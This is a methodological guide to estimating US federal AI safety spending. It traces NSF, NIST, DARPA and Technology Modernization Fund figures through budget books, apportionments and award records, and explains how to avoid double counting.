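The House committee proposes $7.0 billion, 77% more than the request. COSSA's *Analysis of the FY 2027 House CJS Appropriations Bill* (2026) reports that the House would also follow the administration in moving STEM Education into the research account, but it does not give an amount for the directorate. AI would receive about $770 million of the House total at its FY2025 share of 11%, or about $1.16 billion at the 17% share in the request. Neither figure belongs on the record sheet, because the House did not propose an AI total.

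Moving STEM Education changes what the research account's total covers. Several published comparisons are wrong because they don't account for this move or because they use an unsuitable baseline.

| Comparison | Change as usually reported | Adjusted change | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research account, FY2025 to FY2026 | −14.0% | 0% | COSSA's FY2025 figure includes $1,172 million for STEM Education, but its FY2026 figure does not |
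| Research account, FY2026 to House FY2027 | −10.3% | −20.6% | The House figure includes STEM Education, but the FY2026 figure does not |
| All of NSF, FY2025 to FY2026 | −3.4% | −0.9% | The FY2025 total includes $234 million that NSF could not spend |

The $234 million was for research equipment and facilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The National Science Foundation (NSF)*, Congress labeled it emergency funding, and the President canceled it after deciding that it was not for emergency needs.

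NSF restates its FY2025 figures in the FY2027 request to match the proposed structure, which also separates polar programs from geosciences and moves some smaller programs. The restated figures can be compared with those for FY2027 but not with those in an older request. Closing the social sciences directorate would also distort comparisons, because NSF would transfer some of that directorate's continuing grants to other directorates, where any AI grants among them would look like growth. A coder can avoid this by following each program or award and recording its directorate in a separate column for each year.

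### Computing infrastructure

The FY2026 agreement includes $30 million for the pilot of the National AI Research Resource, NSF's shared computing program for AI researchers. This is one of the few AI directives to NSF with a clear sum, but it is a poor measure of safety spending because NSF has changed how it describes the program while the money still buys much the same thing. The Computing Research Association's analysis, *NSF FY2025 Request* (2024), quotes NSF's earlier description of the pilot, also for $30 million, as a way to "advance trustworthy AI". In its FY2027 request, NSF wants to move the resource beyond the pilot stage "to drive US AI innovation and discovery".

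The resource would succeed if it let more researchers do more AI work of any kind, so the $30 million stays at level 3. If usage records showed that safety projects took 5% of the computing time, about $1.5 million would have supported safety work. That estimate would be useful in the notes, but neither Congress nor NSF would have set that sum aside for safety.

The $30 million also should not be added separately to the broad count, because NSF already includes the resource in its AI theme. The Leadership-Class Computing Facility, a supercomputing project for which NSF requests $81.45 million in FY2027, gets a 0 because it serves science in general and its money comes from the construction account.

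The House committee's other AI directives to NSF for FY2027 are broader still. The committee tells the agency to prioritize AI and quantum computing and encourages research on AI's implications for society, but COSSA's account of the report gives no sum for either. The social sciences directorate would normally handle research on society, and the House bill neither supports nor rejects the plan to close that directorate.

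## DARPA: reading program descriptions and their sums

DARPA's budget book is much more detailed than NSF's request. It describes the purpose of each named research program in a paragraph and lists the program's funding for three fiscal years, so a coder can often enter a safety sum directly instead of estimating a share of a larger theme. Deciding whether a program counts as safety work is harder, because many of DARPA's AI programs combine work on assurance, meaning evidence that a system will behave as required, with work on making the system more capable.

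DARPA reports an enacted FY2026 budget of $4.322 billion and an FY2027 request of $5.039 billion, 17% more. These totals are little help in estimating AI safety spending because they cover fields from weapons to medicine.

### From the appropriation down to the program

DARPA shares an appropriation called Research, Development, Test and Evaluation, Defense-Wide, with other defense agencies. Its part consists of program elements, which it divides into projects and then programs. The table traces one program through these levels in DARPA's *Exhibit R-2, RDT&E Budget Item Justification* (2019), part of the FY2020 budget book.

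| Level | Example | FY2020 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| Program element | 0602303E, Information and Communications Technology | 442.556 |
| Project | IT-04, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis | 161.168 |
| Program | Assured Autonomy | 25.550 |

In DARPA's element numbers, the first four digits show the stage of research: 0601 for basic research, 0602 for applied research and 0603 for advanced technology development. The final E stands for DARPA. Defense officials shorten the stages to 6.1, 6.2 and 6.3, which can help a coder find a new program. For example, Grosof's (2026) presentation to possible applicants, *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA)*, labels the program 6.1, so its money should be in an element that begins with 0601.

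The R-1 lists every program element in the Defense Department, one per line. An R-2 exhibit explains one element, and an R-2A exhibit explains one project and the programs in it. The department's comptroller publishes the Defense-Wide research books. DARPA is in Volume 1 of five, according to the table of volumes in the Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Fiscal Year (FY) 2026 Budget Estimates* (2025).

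Recent budget requests in the R-1 come in two parts, so a coder should record which part a DARPA sum comes from. The second part in each year appears to be money that Congress would have to provide outside the annual defense bill. For Defense-Wide research in FY2026, the Department of Defense listed $33.9 billion in the first part and $8.9 billion in the second. For FY2027, the same department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, listed $55.7 billion and $100.5 billion.

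### One entry, field by field

The Assured Autonomy entry has all the usual fields. Its sums are in millions of dollars.

| Field | DARPA's entry | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| Exhibit and date | R-2A, March 2019 | The project-level form in the FY2020 book |
| Appropriation and budget activity | 0400 / 2 | Defense-Wide research money, for applied research |
| Program element | 0602303E | The unit listed in the R-1 |
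| Project | IT-04 | The group of programs that includes this one |
| Title | Assured Autonomy | The name to search for in other years |
| Description | Work "to guarantee safety properties in uncertain environments" | The main evidence for the code |
| FY2019 plans | Algorithms that enforce safety constraints, among other tasks | Work in the year already under way |
| FY2020 plans | Monitors that detect when conditions no longer match the training data, among other tasks | Work the request would pay for |
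| Increase/decrease statement | Faster development, and tests on several platforms | DARPA's reason for the change in funding |
| FY2018 | 15.700 | The last completed year, after transfers |
| FY2019 | 17.520 | DARPA's estimate for the current year |
| FY2020 | 25.550 | The request |

The oldest figure, which budget staff often call the "actual", shows the money available for a year's program, not what DARPA committed. The Department of Defense's *Exhibit R-1 FY 2025 President's Budget* (2024) uses "Actuals" as a column heading in a table of total obligational authority, the department's measure of that available money. The figure belongs under budget authority on the record sheet, and a coder who wants obligations needs another source.

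The middle figure is normally the amount Congress enacted. In the FY2025 R-1, however, the middle column contained the FY2024 request, adjusted for the stopgap law, because Congress had not finished the FY2024 appropriations when the department issued its FY2025 request in March 2024.

The R-2 and R-2A exhibits also project funding four years beyond the request, though only for elements and projects. These projections can change quickly. In 2018 DARPA expected to request $376.9 million for the Information and Communications Technology element in FY2020, but a year later it requested $442.6 million, 17% more, and attributed the increase to new AI programs.

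Copying sums out of the PDF is a common source of mistakes, because DARPA prints them beside each entry but the copied text often puts them at the bottom of the page. For example, Assured Autonomy's sums end up after its FY2019 plans, and the rest of the entry is on the next page. Adding up the programs' sums is a good check. The eight programs in the AI project come to $161.168 million for FY2020, which matches the project's total. The file for this element also includes a machine-readable copy, which keeps each sum with its year and lists FY2018 accomplishments that the printed pages omit.

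### The programs and their published sums

DARPA has run several programs on the reliability, robustness or assurance of AI since the late 2010s.

| Program | Purpose | Call for proposals | Sums ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explainable Artificial Intelligence | Models that can explain their conclusions to users | Before FY2018 | FY2018: 17.446; FY2019: 18.830; FY2020 request: 26.050 |
| Assured Autonomy | Safety guarantees for systems that learn | Before FY2018 | FY2018: 15.700; FY2019: 17.520; FY2020 request: 25.550 |
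| Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) | Defenses against inputs made to fool AI models | February 2019 | To copy from the FY2020 and later books |
| Assured Neuro-Symbolic Learning and Reasoning (ANSR) | AI that combines learning with explicit logic | June 2022 | FY2023: 9.620; FY2024: 14.000; FY2025: 19.000; FY2026 request: 4.000 |
| AI Quantified (AIQ) | Mathematical guarantees of what an AI system can do | 2024 | To copy from the FY2025 and later books |
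| Securing AI for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER) | Security and robustness of military AI | March 2025 | To copy from the FY2026 and later books |
| CLARA | AI whose reasoning people can verify | By February 2026 | To copy from the FY2026 and later books |

The ANSR figures come from *Intelligent Partnership in War* (2025), an article by the defense market research firm Forecast International. The article attributes all four figures to the FY2026 book, but that book covers only FY2024 to FY2026, so the FY2023 figure almost certainly comes from an earlier book. A coder should check each figure against DARPA's own pages.

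The figures also show that DARPA still published program sums in June 2025. The Missile Defense Agency's *Exhibit R-2A, RDT&E Project Justification* (2025), from the same month, uses the same three-year layout. The FY2027 book should provide a revised FY2025 figure, an updated FY2026 figure and the FY2027 request. If an entry in that book has a description but no sums, the FY2026 request remains the last published figure and the FY2027 cell stays blank.

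DARPA's calls for proposals help to identify the right entries. For example, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), dated 12 March 2025, gives the full program name to search for. But a program may not be in the most obvious project. DARPA posted *Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD)* (2019) a month before the FY2020 book, yet GARD is not among the programs in that book's applied AI project. Other projects worth checking are cybersecurity and, in DARPA's basic research element, mathematics and computer science.

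GARD belongs at level 1 once the coder finds its sum. When DARPA (2021) released GARD's test tools and datasets to other researchers, it called attacks on machine learning a "safety challenge" and gave the disruption of a self-driving vehicle as an example of the harm.

Contract notices cannot supply the missing figures. SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025) records an AIQ award of $1,768,725 to SRI International, a research institute, in May 2025. That amount covers only one contractor, and DARPA would pay it from the program's budget, so adding it to the sum in the budget book would count the money twice.

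Campaign totals are even less useful. Forecast International reports that DARPA devoted $2 billion in 2018 to AI Next, a campaign to develop new kinds of AI. The applied AI project had only $69.2 million in FY2018, so the campaign figure must cover several years, many other projects, or both.

### Coding assurance and mixed programs

Assured Autonomy is a fairly easy level 1 case. DARPA explains in the entry that existing testing and verification methods work only for systems that do not learn and operate in well-understood environments. The program is meant to extend those methods to systems that use machine learning. DARPA also wants the military to deploy autonomous systems faster, but the program would succeed by showing that these systems operate safely, so its whole sum belongs in the strict count.

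ANSR is a harder case. In its announcement of the program, DARPA (2022) wrote that high levels of autonomy "still remain elusive" for two reasons. First, machine learning lacks transparency, interpretability and robustness, and it needs too much data and computing power. Second, older rule-based systems can be assured, but they cope badly with real-world uncertainty. ANSR aims to combine the two approaches. Forecast International describes the hoped-for result as systems that handle situations unlike their training data and supply evidence that people can trust them.

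One can reasonably argue that all of ANSR belongs at level 1 because its new algorithms are a means of making AI safer. "Assured" is the first word of the program's name, and the algorithms include explicit logic partly because people can check it. In DARPA's *ANSRs to Hard AI Questions* (2023), program manager Alvaro Velasquez calls safe operation "integral to trust".

But a system that needs less data and copes better with new situations is also more capable. The program's single sum pays for both safety and capability, so ANSR belongs at level 2.

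Splitting the sum by contractor does not separate assurance spending from the rest. Intelligence Community News' *DARPA launches ANSR program* lists eight organizations that would develop algorithms and architectures, four of which would also develop methods for assurance. Without a breakdown of those four organizations' contracts, counting half of the program, or any other share, would be a guess.

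Whether to count ANSR matters because the program is large compared with NIST's AI center. In FY2024, ANSR had $14.0 million and the center's ceiling was $10 million, so a strict count of the two would be at most $10 million without ANSR and $24 million with it. Over the four years in the table, counting ANSR adds $46.6 million. A coder should publish the strict count without ANSR and show the mixed programs on a separate line, so readers who disagree can add them.

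AIQ is closer to Assured Autonomy. In its call for proposals, DARPA links the program to "safe and responsible operation" and to reducing the likelihood and consequences of failure. The program's purpose is to establish what an AI system can and cannot do, and when. This meets the rule for reliability work, so the strict count should include AIQ if the description in the budget book matches the call.

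CLARA is more like ANSR. DARPA's *Compositional Learning-And-Reasoning for AI Complex Systems Engineering (CLARA) Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2026) quotes the call's definition of assurance as "verifiability with strong explainability to humans", based on automated logical proofs and vetted building blocks. But Grosof describes the aim as new foundations for learning and reasoning that can provide high assurance. The program also has to develop the new kind of AI that would have this assurance, so level 2 fits better.

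### How far the total moves

The FY2020 book shows how much these choices affect a whole project. The Explainable Artificial Intelligence program qualifies for level 1 because it aims to produce models that people can interpret.

The description of Accelerating Artificial Intelligence, a $24.1 million program, includes ensuring the robustness of AI systems but gives no separate sum for that work, so the program is level 2. The word "trustworthiness" also appears several times, mostly in connection with using AI to vet people, which is not AI safety work. Human-Machine Symbiosis, another program in the project, would create "human-aligned agent technologies", but these are assistants that learn to support individual operators. This program is research on AI that might include some safety work, so it is level 3.

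The other four programs would use AI to interpret conflicting reports, translate languages, merge databases and follow complex events. All four get a 0.

| What the coder counts ($ million) | FY2018 | FY2019 | FY2020 request | Growth, FY2018 to FY2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assured Autonomy only | 15.700 | 17.520 | 25.550 | 63% |
| Both level 1 programs | 33.146 | 36.350 | 51.600 | 56% |
| All programs at levels 1, 2 and 3 | 33.146 | 44.954 | 92.583 | 179% |
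| The whole AI project | 69.197 | 96.864 | 161.168 | 133% |

The largest FY2020 total is more than six times the smallest. The strict count, in the second row, is 32% of the project's total. The broad count should use sums for individual programs where DARPA gives them, instead of the project's total, because $68.6 million of the FY2020 request was for programs whose descriptions rule them out.

Searching beyond the AI project turns up more doubtful cases. In the cybersecurity project, DARPA requested $22.5 million to develop "safe and reliable autonomous software agents" that would find and disable malware on networks of hijacked devices. DARPA does not describe the agents as AI in the entry, so the program gets a 0, with a note in case another document shows that they use machine learning.

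### One year's figure in three books

DARPA's figure for a given year can change with each budget book it issues. As an example, the table compares the figures for Defense Research Sciences, the program element that held much of DARPA's basic research, in the exhibits of May 2017, February 2018 and March 2019.

| Book | FY2017 ($ million) | FY2018 ($ million) | FY2019 ($ million) | FY2020 ($ million) |
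|---|---|---|---|---|
| FY2018 request | 362.297 | 432.347 | 410.178 | 405.698 |
| FY2019 request | 356.861 | 432.347 | 422.130 | 413.970 |
| FY2020 request | Not included | 403.448 | 422.680 | 432.284 |

The FY2018 column begins with a request of $432.3 million. The figure was the same a year later, but DARPA issued that second book before Congress passed full-year FY2018 appropriations in March 2018, so the repeated figure does not show that Congress had approved the request. The last figure, $403.4 million, is 6.7% below the request.

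The cut did not affect every project. The element's mathematics and computer science project rose from $169.1 million in the second book to $174.7 million in the third, so reducing every program by 6.7% would give the wrong result for at least some of them.

The change in the Information and Communications Technology element is more routine. DARPA requested $392.784 million for FY2018 in its May 2017 applied research exhibit, but the FY2020 book lists $379.578 million for that year. All of the $13.206 million difference went to federal programs that reserve part of agencies' research money for small companies. Some of that money may still have paid for AI work, though not under the original program names.

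The transfer also distorts growth rates. DARPA had already subtracted the small-business money from the element's FY2018 figure but not from its FY2019 figure, which is 6.7% higher. If the FY2019 figure later fell by the same 3.4%, growth would be about 3%.

Program sums go through the same stages. The $4.0 million requested for ANSR in FY2026 should appear again as the current-year estimate in the FY2027 book and as the prior-year figure in the FY2028 book. The record sheet needs a separate row for each book, because replacing the old number would erase DARPA's original request.

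### When a program ends or moves

ANSR's funding would fall by 79%, from $19.0 million in FY2025 to $4.0 million in FY2026. Forecast International attributes the decrease to the program's move to another project, MSL-05, and probably also to its near completion. Completion is the more convincing explanation, because a move alone would reduce the total only if some of the money stayed elsewhere. DARPA programs often end with a small sum. In the FY2020 book, for example, a language program's funding fell from $19.2 million to $4.0 million over two years as its development work wound down. A coder should still search the whole FY2026 book for ANSR in case it has money in more than one project.

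The end of one program is weak evidence that DARPA is losing interest in assurance. DARPA issued the calls for AIQ, SABER and CLARA after the one for ANSR, and their funding may have grown as ANSR's fell. We can tell whether total spending on assurance fell only by adding the programs' funding together.

A dash in the table is also ambiguous, because the program may have ended or moved to another element. The FY2020 book shows $18.0 million in FY2018 for HIVE, a computer hardware program, and dashes for the next two years. According to the last sentence of its description, HIVE moved to another element in FY2019. Plan X, a cyber warfare program, also has dashes after $4.0 million in FY2018, but DARPA describes it entirely in the past tense and mentions no move, so it had probably ended.

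The FY2026 request moved much more work. HigherGov, a commercial database of government budgets and contracts, lists totals for several of the affected program elements.

| Element | Stage | FY2026 request ($ million) |
|---|---|---|
| 0601101E, Defense Research Sciences | Basic research | 0 |
| 0601122E, Emerging Opportunities | Basic research | 360.5 |
| 0602303E, Information and Communications Technology | Applied research | 0 |
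| 0603467E, DARPA Advanced Technology Development | Advanced technology development | 1,733.5 |
| 0603469E, Advanced Enabling Technologies | Advanced technology development | 345.6 |

HigherGov's pages on *Defense Research Sciences* and *Information & Communications Technology* show no FY2026 request for either element, but its page on *Emerging Opportunities* describes a new element that takes over earlier basic research. The applied AI project also seems to have continued under a new code, because MSL-05, where Forecast International places ANSR, has the same name as the old IT-04, Artificial Intelligence and Human-Machine Symbiosis. A coder who followed only the old element numbers would wrongly record the end of two large bodies of research.

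New projects can make spending appear to grow when existing work has only been relabeled. Forecast International's *DARPA's Advanced Technology Development and Commercialization* (2026) lists two projects with no money in FY2024 or FY2025 and a combined request of $1,419 million for FY2026. It describes them as new starts that combine work DARPA previously funded elsewhere. Most of the apparent growth is therefore probably relabeled work. The larger project, at $974 million, includes classified programs without public descriptions, according to HigherGov's *DARPA Advanced Technology Development*.

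The new elements are too broad to replace missing program sums. HigherGov's *Advanced Enabling Technologies* describes an element that combines AI with electronics, quantum science, materials and cyber technology. Adding the element's $345.6 million to the broad count would include much work unrelated to AI.

### What the defense explanatory statement adds

The explanatory statement for the defense bill includes tables that compare the requested and final amounts for each program element, with short reasons for the changes. The tables rarely show how Congress changed funding for an individual program within an element.

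The statement's definitions help explain why. The FY2026 text published by the Senate Appropriations Committee defines a "program, project, and activity" as the most specific budget item in the act, the related committee reports and classified annexes, or the department's P-1 and R-1 lists. The P-1 covers equipment purchases, and the R-1 covers research by program element. Congress normally tracks nothing smaller than the element unless it names a DARPA program in those texts, so ANSR could lose money even if its element received the full amount DARPA requested.

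Congress's changes for FY2019 show how little a table may reveal about safety work. Lawmakers added $25.0 million to the Information and Communications Technology element for "DARPA Foundational and Applied Artificial Intelligence" and made general reductions of $15.35 million, for a net gain of $9.65 million. DARPA put the addition in its AI project, which grew by 40% that year but would have grown by 4% without it.

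DARPA planned to use the $25 million to model sequences of events and to apply language and vision technology to chemistry. Neither is safety work, so the addition should get a 0. A coder can only know that from DARPA's next book, because the name in the table is so general that it might suggest some of the money was for assurance.

A reduction is just as hard to assign to a program. If Congress cut the element that contains ANSR by 5%, DARPA could take the money from ANSR, from another program or from several. The coder should keep the program's requested amount, leave its enacted cell blank and record the cut beside the element. The middle column of the next book may show how DARPA divided the cut.

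The Defense Department's DD 1414 form can confirm the enacted amount for a DARPA element months before the next budget book appears, although it will rarely give one for ANSR or AIQ. The form sets the starting amounts against which the department measures later transfers of money. The Department of War's *FY 2026 DD 1414 Base for Reprogramming Actions* lists each change that Congress made to the request, with a reason. In one entry, it starts with $35.35 billion, subtracts $200 million as "excess to need" and another $2.66 billion to match the final budget tables, and ends at $32.49 billion.

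## Checking plans against money committed and finding other sources

Most of the figures collected so far are requests, directives and appropriations. Five kinds of record show what happened to the money afterward, but none lists AI safety spending separately.

| Record | Finest usual detail | Usual delay | Public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Actual" column in the agency's next budget justification | Program or project | Six months or more after the year ends | Yes |
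| Spend plan | Program, sometimes a named activity | Due 45 days after enactment for FY2026, but often late | Often not |
| Budget execution report (form SF 133) | Account | Some weeks after the reporting period | Yes |
| Apportionment, OMB's approval to use the money | Account, with a few named purposes | Two business days by law | Yes, with a gap in 2025 |
| Award record on USAspending | Single grant or contract | About a month; 90 days for defense contracts | Yes, except classified awards |

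### Actuals, plans and account reports

The most detailed check on NIST's AI spending is the "actual" column in its next budget submission, which gives obligations for the whole AI line but not for the AI center. This check works only if the column is headed "Actual". In its FY2026 submission, NIST labeled the FY2024 column "Enacted", although that year had ended about eight months earlier. The table shows $5.7 million of the research account uncommitted at the end of FY2024, but the following submission shows $51.2 million at the start of FY2025, so $45.5 million that NIST had shown as committed was still available. The following submission's figures begin with FY2025, so neither document gives actual obligations for FY2024. A coder can catch such errors by comparing each year's closing balance with the next year's opening balance.

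Budget execution reports show each account's resources, obligations and remaining balance during the year. Readers can use them to confirm an account total but not an AI figure. The reports can also be revised. In its FY2027 submission, NIST raised an old balance in its working capital fund by $1.3 million to match a revised report.

A report on NIST's research account will also look too high beside the agency's own table, which leaves out the account's money from the 2022 semiconductor law. Obligations from that money were $113.7 million in FY2025, so the report should show about $957.6 million, not the table's $843.9 million.

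An apportionment divides an account by quarter, by purpose, or both, and an agency may not spend beyond it. OMB (2026) approved a version for NIST's research account on 10 April 2026 that has separate lines for semiconductor work, disaster relief and projects requested by members of Congress, but none for AI or the center. NIST's AI appropriation is part of the $907.8 million that OMB divides only by quarter.

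Two recent spending laws require OMB to post apportionments publicly within two business days, according to The Hill's *Appeals court orders Trump administration restore public funding tracker*. OMB took the database offline on about 24 March 2025. The U.S. District Court's *Order* (2025) required OMB to restore it and to supply the documents from the missing months. The site returned on 15 August, according to Roll Call's *White House restores spending database it sought to keep secret* (2025), though Democrats said some data was still missing. Anyone using an apportionment as evidence should therefore save a copy.

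A spend plan could divide the AI line between the center and NIST's other work, which no other record in the table is likely to do. But it shows only what the agency intends to spend, so actual obligations are better evidence. The lack of a published plan doesn't mean the money is frozen. OMB had apportioned NIST's full FY2026 appropriation by 10 April, yet Gates and Szakal still listed the spend plan as under review in June.

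### Matching an award to an account and a year

USAspending can show who received the money. In September 2024, NIST announced $6 million for Carnegie Mellon University to set up an AI research center on its campus. The steps below use that award as an example.

1. Search by recipient, agency and date. Here that means assistance awards from NIST to Carnegie Mellon from September to December 2024.
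2. Open the transaction history and assign each obligation to a fiscal year by its date. Anything NIST signed by 30 September belongs to FY2024, and anything later to FY2025. The coder should enter these amounts, not the announced $6 million, because agencies often commit a large award in installments.
3. Check the account that paid. NIST's research account is 013-0500, where 013 stands for the Commerce Department. A different number would mean that the money came from outside the appropriation being checked.
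4. Check how long the money was available. NIST's account carries the code X, for money with no expiry date, so the record shows when NIST committed the money but not which year's appropriation it came from. DARPA's research money normally lasts two years, and its code names both.
5. Code the description. The Commerce Secretary linked the award to "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI, but described its purpose as boosting AI research and training new scientists. That supports level 3 unless the award's own description is more specific.
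6. Compare the award with the plan. The four senators who asked for the institute's first $10 million expected it to help pay for a joint research center, and this is probably that center.

If so, the $6 million is part of the FY2024 ceiling, and adding the two would count it twice. The award belongs on the record sheet as evidence of how NIST used its money, but it doesn't increase the total.

### Common faults in award data

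Short descriptions are often too vague to code. *NIST Invests in Manufacturing, Cybersecurity, and Small Businesses* (Lamb, 2026) describes a $20 million partnership between NIST and the nonprofit MITRE to set up two AI research centers, one for manufacturing and one for cybersecurity. The stated purpose is to apply AI in those fields, so the award gets a 0. But the cybersecurity center might also study attacks on AI systems, and a single award amount would not show how much went to that work. The award is large enough to matter because it is nearly twice the $11 million base of NIST's AI center.

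Awards that last several years cause both overcounting and undercounting. A coder who enters the full announced value in the first year overstates that year if the agency pays in installments. Someone who searches only for new awards will miss later installments on old ones. Agencies also cancel unused commitments, and these cancellations appear as negative transactions that should reduce the award's total.

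Subawards are sums that a recipient passes on to another organization, such as a partner university. USAspending lists them separately, based on the recipient's reports, and generally includes only first-level subawards above about $30,000. They help show who did the work, but adding them to the main award would count the same money twice, because the award already includes them.

The largest omission is staff salaries, which never appear as awards. NIST's AI line is part of a program that also covers quantum science and biotechnology. The program's obligations in FY2025 were $138.6 million.

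| Type of cost, FY2025 | $ million | Share of program |
|---|---|---|
| Pay and benefits | 75.8 | 55% |
| Research contracts | 12.6 | 9% |
| Grants | 11.6 | 8% |
| Goods and services from other federal bodies | 9.4 | 7% |
| Everything else | 29.1 | 21% |

Grants and research contracts, the easiest costs to find on USAspending, were 17% of the total. NIST does not publish this breakdown for AI alone. If each year of full-time work by its AI staff cost the program's average of about $238,000, the 67 years they worked would have cost about $15.9 million, or 42% of obligations on the AI line. A total built from award records would therefore miss much of the spending at a body like NIST's AI center, whose own staff test models. It would be more complete for NSF, which spends most of its money on grants.

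### The Technology Modernization Fund investment

In July 2024, the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced $10 million for the AI Safety Institute from the Technology Modernization Fund. The fund pays for technology projects across the government. GSA's *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024) describes the purpose of the $10 million as creating evaluation tools, testing AI models and safeguards, issuing safety guidance and conducting research. All of it qualifies for level 1, but the remaining $3.8 million of the $13.8 million announced does not, because it was for a nuclear emergency data system.

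NIST's own submissions don't name the fund. They list transfers from GSA for "IT modernization" of $5.7 million in FY2024 and $4.3 million in FY2025. These transfers are almost certainly the $10 million, and the apportionments link them to the fund.

OpenOMB's *Scientific and Technical Research and Services*, a readable copy of the FY2024 apportionment, has a footnote that assigns the first transfer, of $5.7 million, to "Pioneering AI Safety for a Smarter Future", the project's name in GSA's announcement. OpenOMB's FY2025 page of the same title shows the account's Technology Modernization Fund line rising by exactly $4.3 million, to $10.0 million, but has no project name.

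The missing name appears in the fund's own account. OpenOMB's *Technology Modernization Fund* shows that the account's first FY2026 apportionment planned a $4.3 million transfer to NIST's research account for "Improving AI Evaluations for a Smarter Future", the project's new name. OMB then changed the amount to zero, most likely because the money had moved before FY2026 began, not because the project was cancelled. NIST had already recorded $4.3 million as received in FY2025, and the fund lists the project as fully transferred. A coder who used the first version of the apportionment would count the $4.3 million twice.

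The balances also agree. NIST carried $81.045 million into FY2026 in its research account, excluding semiconductor money. OMB's apportionment splits the same sum into $75.840 million of ordinary funds and $5.205 million from the Technology Modernization Fund. The opening balance for FY2025 matches too, with the full $5.7 million still unspent.

These balances can be used to estimate when NIST committed the money. The Technology Modernization Fund's *Improving AI evaluations for a smarter future* listed obligations of $6.230 million in April 2026, which is the last figure needed for the estimate.

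| $ million | FY2024 | FY2025 | FY2026, to April |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transferred to NIST | 5.700 | 4.300 | 0 |
| Available to commit | 5.700 | 10.000 | 5.205 |
| Committed by NIST | 0 | 4.795 | 1.435 |
| Left at the end of the period | 5.700 | 5.205 | 3.770 |

The Technology Modernization Fund's *Fiscal Year 2024 Annual Report* (2024) lists the full $10 million under FY2024, the year of the award. That is correct for the investment decision, but NIST received only 57% of the money that year and committed none of it. The record sheet should list budget authority as $5.7 million in FY2024 and $4.3 million in FY2025. The FY2025 amount is especially useful because Congress set no figure for the center that year.

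#### How the same money gets lost or counted twice

The TMF investment is easy to confuse with the appropriation, since both were described as $10 million for the same institute in the same year. FedScoop's *New TMF investments support AI Safety Institute, upgrades to nuclear emergency response* mentions a third $10 million, which Representatives Haley Stevens and Jay Obernolte unsuccessfully asked appropriators to add. Only the investment and the appropriation belong in the record, and the appropriation was for up to $10 million.

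Combining the GSA money with NIST's AI line also risks counting some obligations twice. The line's appropriation excludes transfers, so the GSA money can be added to it without overlap. But NIST reported $38.2 million of obligations on the line in FY2025 and did not state whether this includes the $4.8 million from the fund. If the line had held all $10 million, $22.8 million would have been left at the end of the year, yet NIST carried forward only $14.0 million. NIST may record much of the fund's money elsewhere, or it may divide leftover money among programs by a formula. The combined obligations for FY2025 are therefore best stated as between $38.2 million and $43.0 million.

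Stevens called the investment a "one-time grant", while IFP, a technology policy think tank, calls it a loan. The fund's project page shows that NIST has made 20% of its expected repayment but doesn't give the amount expected. Any repayment would come from NIST's other money, leaving less for other work. Counting it as AI safety spending would count the original investment twice.

IFP puts the center's FY2026 funding at about $15 million by adding the $10 million appropriation to half of the fund's $10 million. This is a reasonable estimate of the most the center could have used that year, because NIST had $5.2 million left from the fund. It is too high as a measure of new money, since the fund transferred nothing in FY2026.

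The fund's other AI projects need separate codes. In FY2024 it put $51 million into projects with AI capabilities, including $18.2 million for generative AI at the State Department, but most of these would use AI rather than study its risks. A closer case is a planned $10.4 million transfer to the Energy Department in FY2026 for emergency response and "AI Security Infrastructure". The name suggests some relevant work but doesn't show how much of the money would go to it. The transfer could support Level 2 at most, and the project's description should show whether even that is justified.

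### Work for other agencies and borrowed staff

Federal agencies can buy services from one another under the Economy Act. If the Department of Homeland Security paid NIST's center $2 million to test a model, the department would report an obligation when it placed the order, and NIST would report another when it used the money. Adding both would count $2 million of testing as $4 million. The simplest rule is to count the buyer's obligation and exclude what NIST calls reimbursable work. If the buyer's records don't identify the project, the coder can use NIST's figure instead and add a note so the project isn't entered again later.

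NIST obligated $113.0 million for research and support work for other federal agencies in FY2025, including $40.3 million for the Defense Department and $15.5 million for Homeland Security. It reported none of this work under AI and expected none in FY2026 or FY2027. This is weak evidence that the center had no paying federal customers, because NIST put most of its reimbursable work and related investments, $160.8 million, under fundamental and applied metrology, a heading broad enough to include some AI testing.

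Staff on loan are harder to find because the borrowing agency sometimes pays nothing for them. IFP recommends that partner agencies lend employees to the center without charge. Their salaries would remain in their home agencies' budgets, so a count of NIST's spending would miss them. The center could also borrow people from universities under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act and pay some or all of their salaries. NIST's obligations would already include those payments, so adding an estimate for the borrowed staff would count them twice.

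Headcounts can fill the gap only roughly. NIST says that most of its scientists split their time among projects with different funding sources, and that it estimates the number of positions for each source statistically. A coder who learns of a loan of staff should record the number of people and the months they worked, but leave any estimate of their cost out of the spending total.

### Private and one-off money

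Private money can make a federal program look larger than it is. For example, Open Philanthropy gave $5 million for NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems program, which has $20.9 million in actual and planned awards. If the gift paid for some of those awards, the federal share is $15.9 million. If the gift was on top of them, the federal share is $20.9 million and the whole program cost $25.9 million.

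The account attached to each award should help settle this, because NSF keeps donations apart from its appropriations. Until someone checks, the record sheet should show both possibilities. The $5 million should also go in a separate column for private funding. Otherwise, someone who later adds philanthropic grants to federal spending may count it twice.

Congress can also provide money outside the annual bills. The July 2025 budget reconciliation law included $150 million for the Energy Department to spend on computing resources that would help scientists use AI in their research, according to *$150M DOE Science Cloud Anchors New Federal AI Push* (Almeida, 2026). On that description, the money gets a 0 because it pays for using AI in science, not for studying AI itself. The coder should take the sum, purpose and expiry date from the law rather than the article.

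A search limited to appropriations acts and their explanatory statements would miss such money. Someone who searches more widely could count it twice, because agencies may include it in their budget tables. For example, the second part of the Defense Department's FY2026 research list probably depends on the reconciliation law, so adding a DARPA sum from that law to a total that includes the second part would count the sum twice.

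The fiscal year of the $150 million is also easy to get wrong. The President signed the law on 4 July 2025, in FY2025, but Almeida presents the money as part of the FY2026 spending bills. Budget authority normally belongs to the year in which it first becomes available, even if the agency commits the money later. Spreading the one-off sum over several years would be an estimate, and repeating the full amount each year would count the same money more than once.

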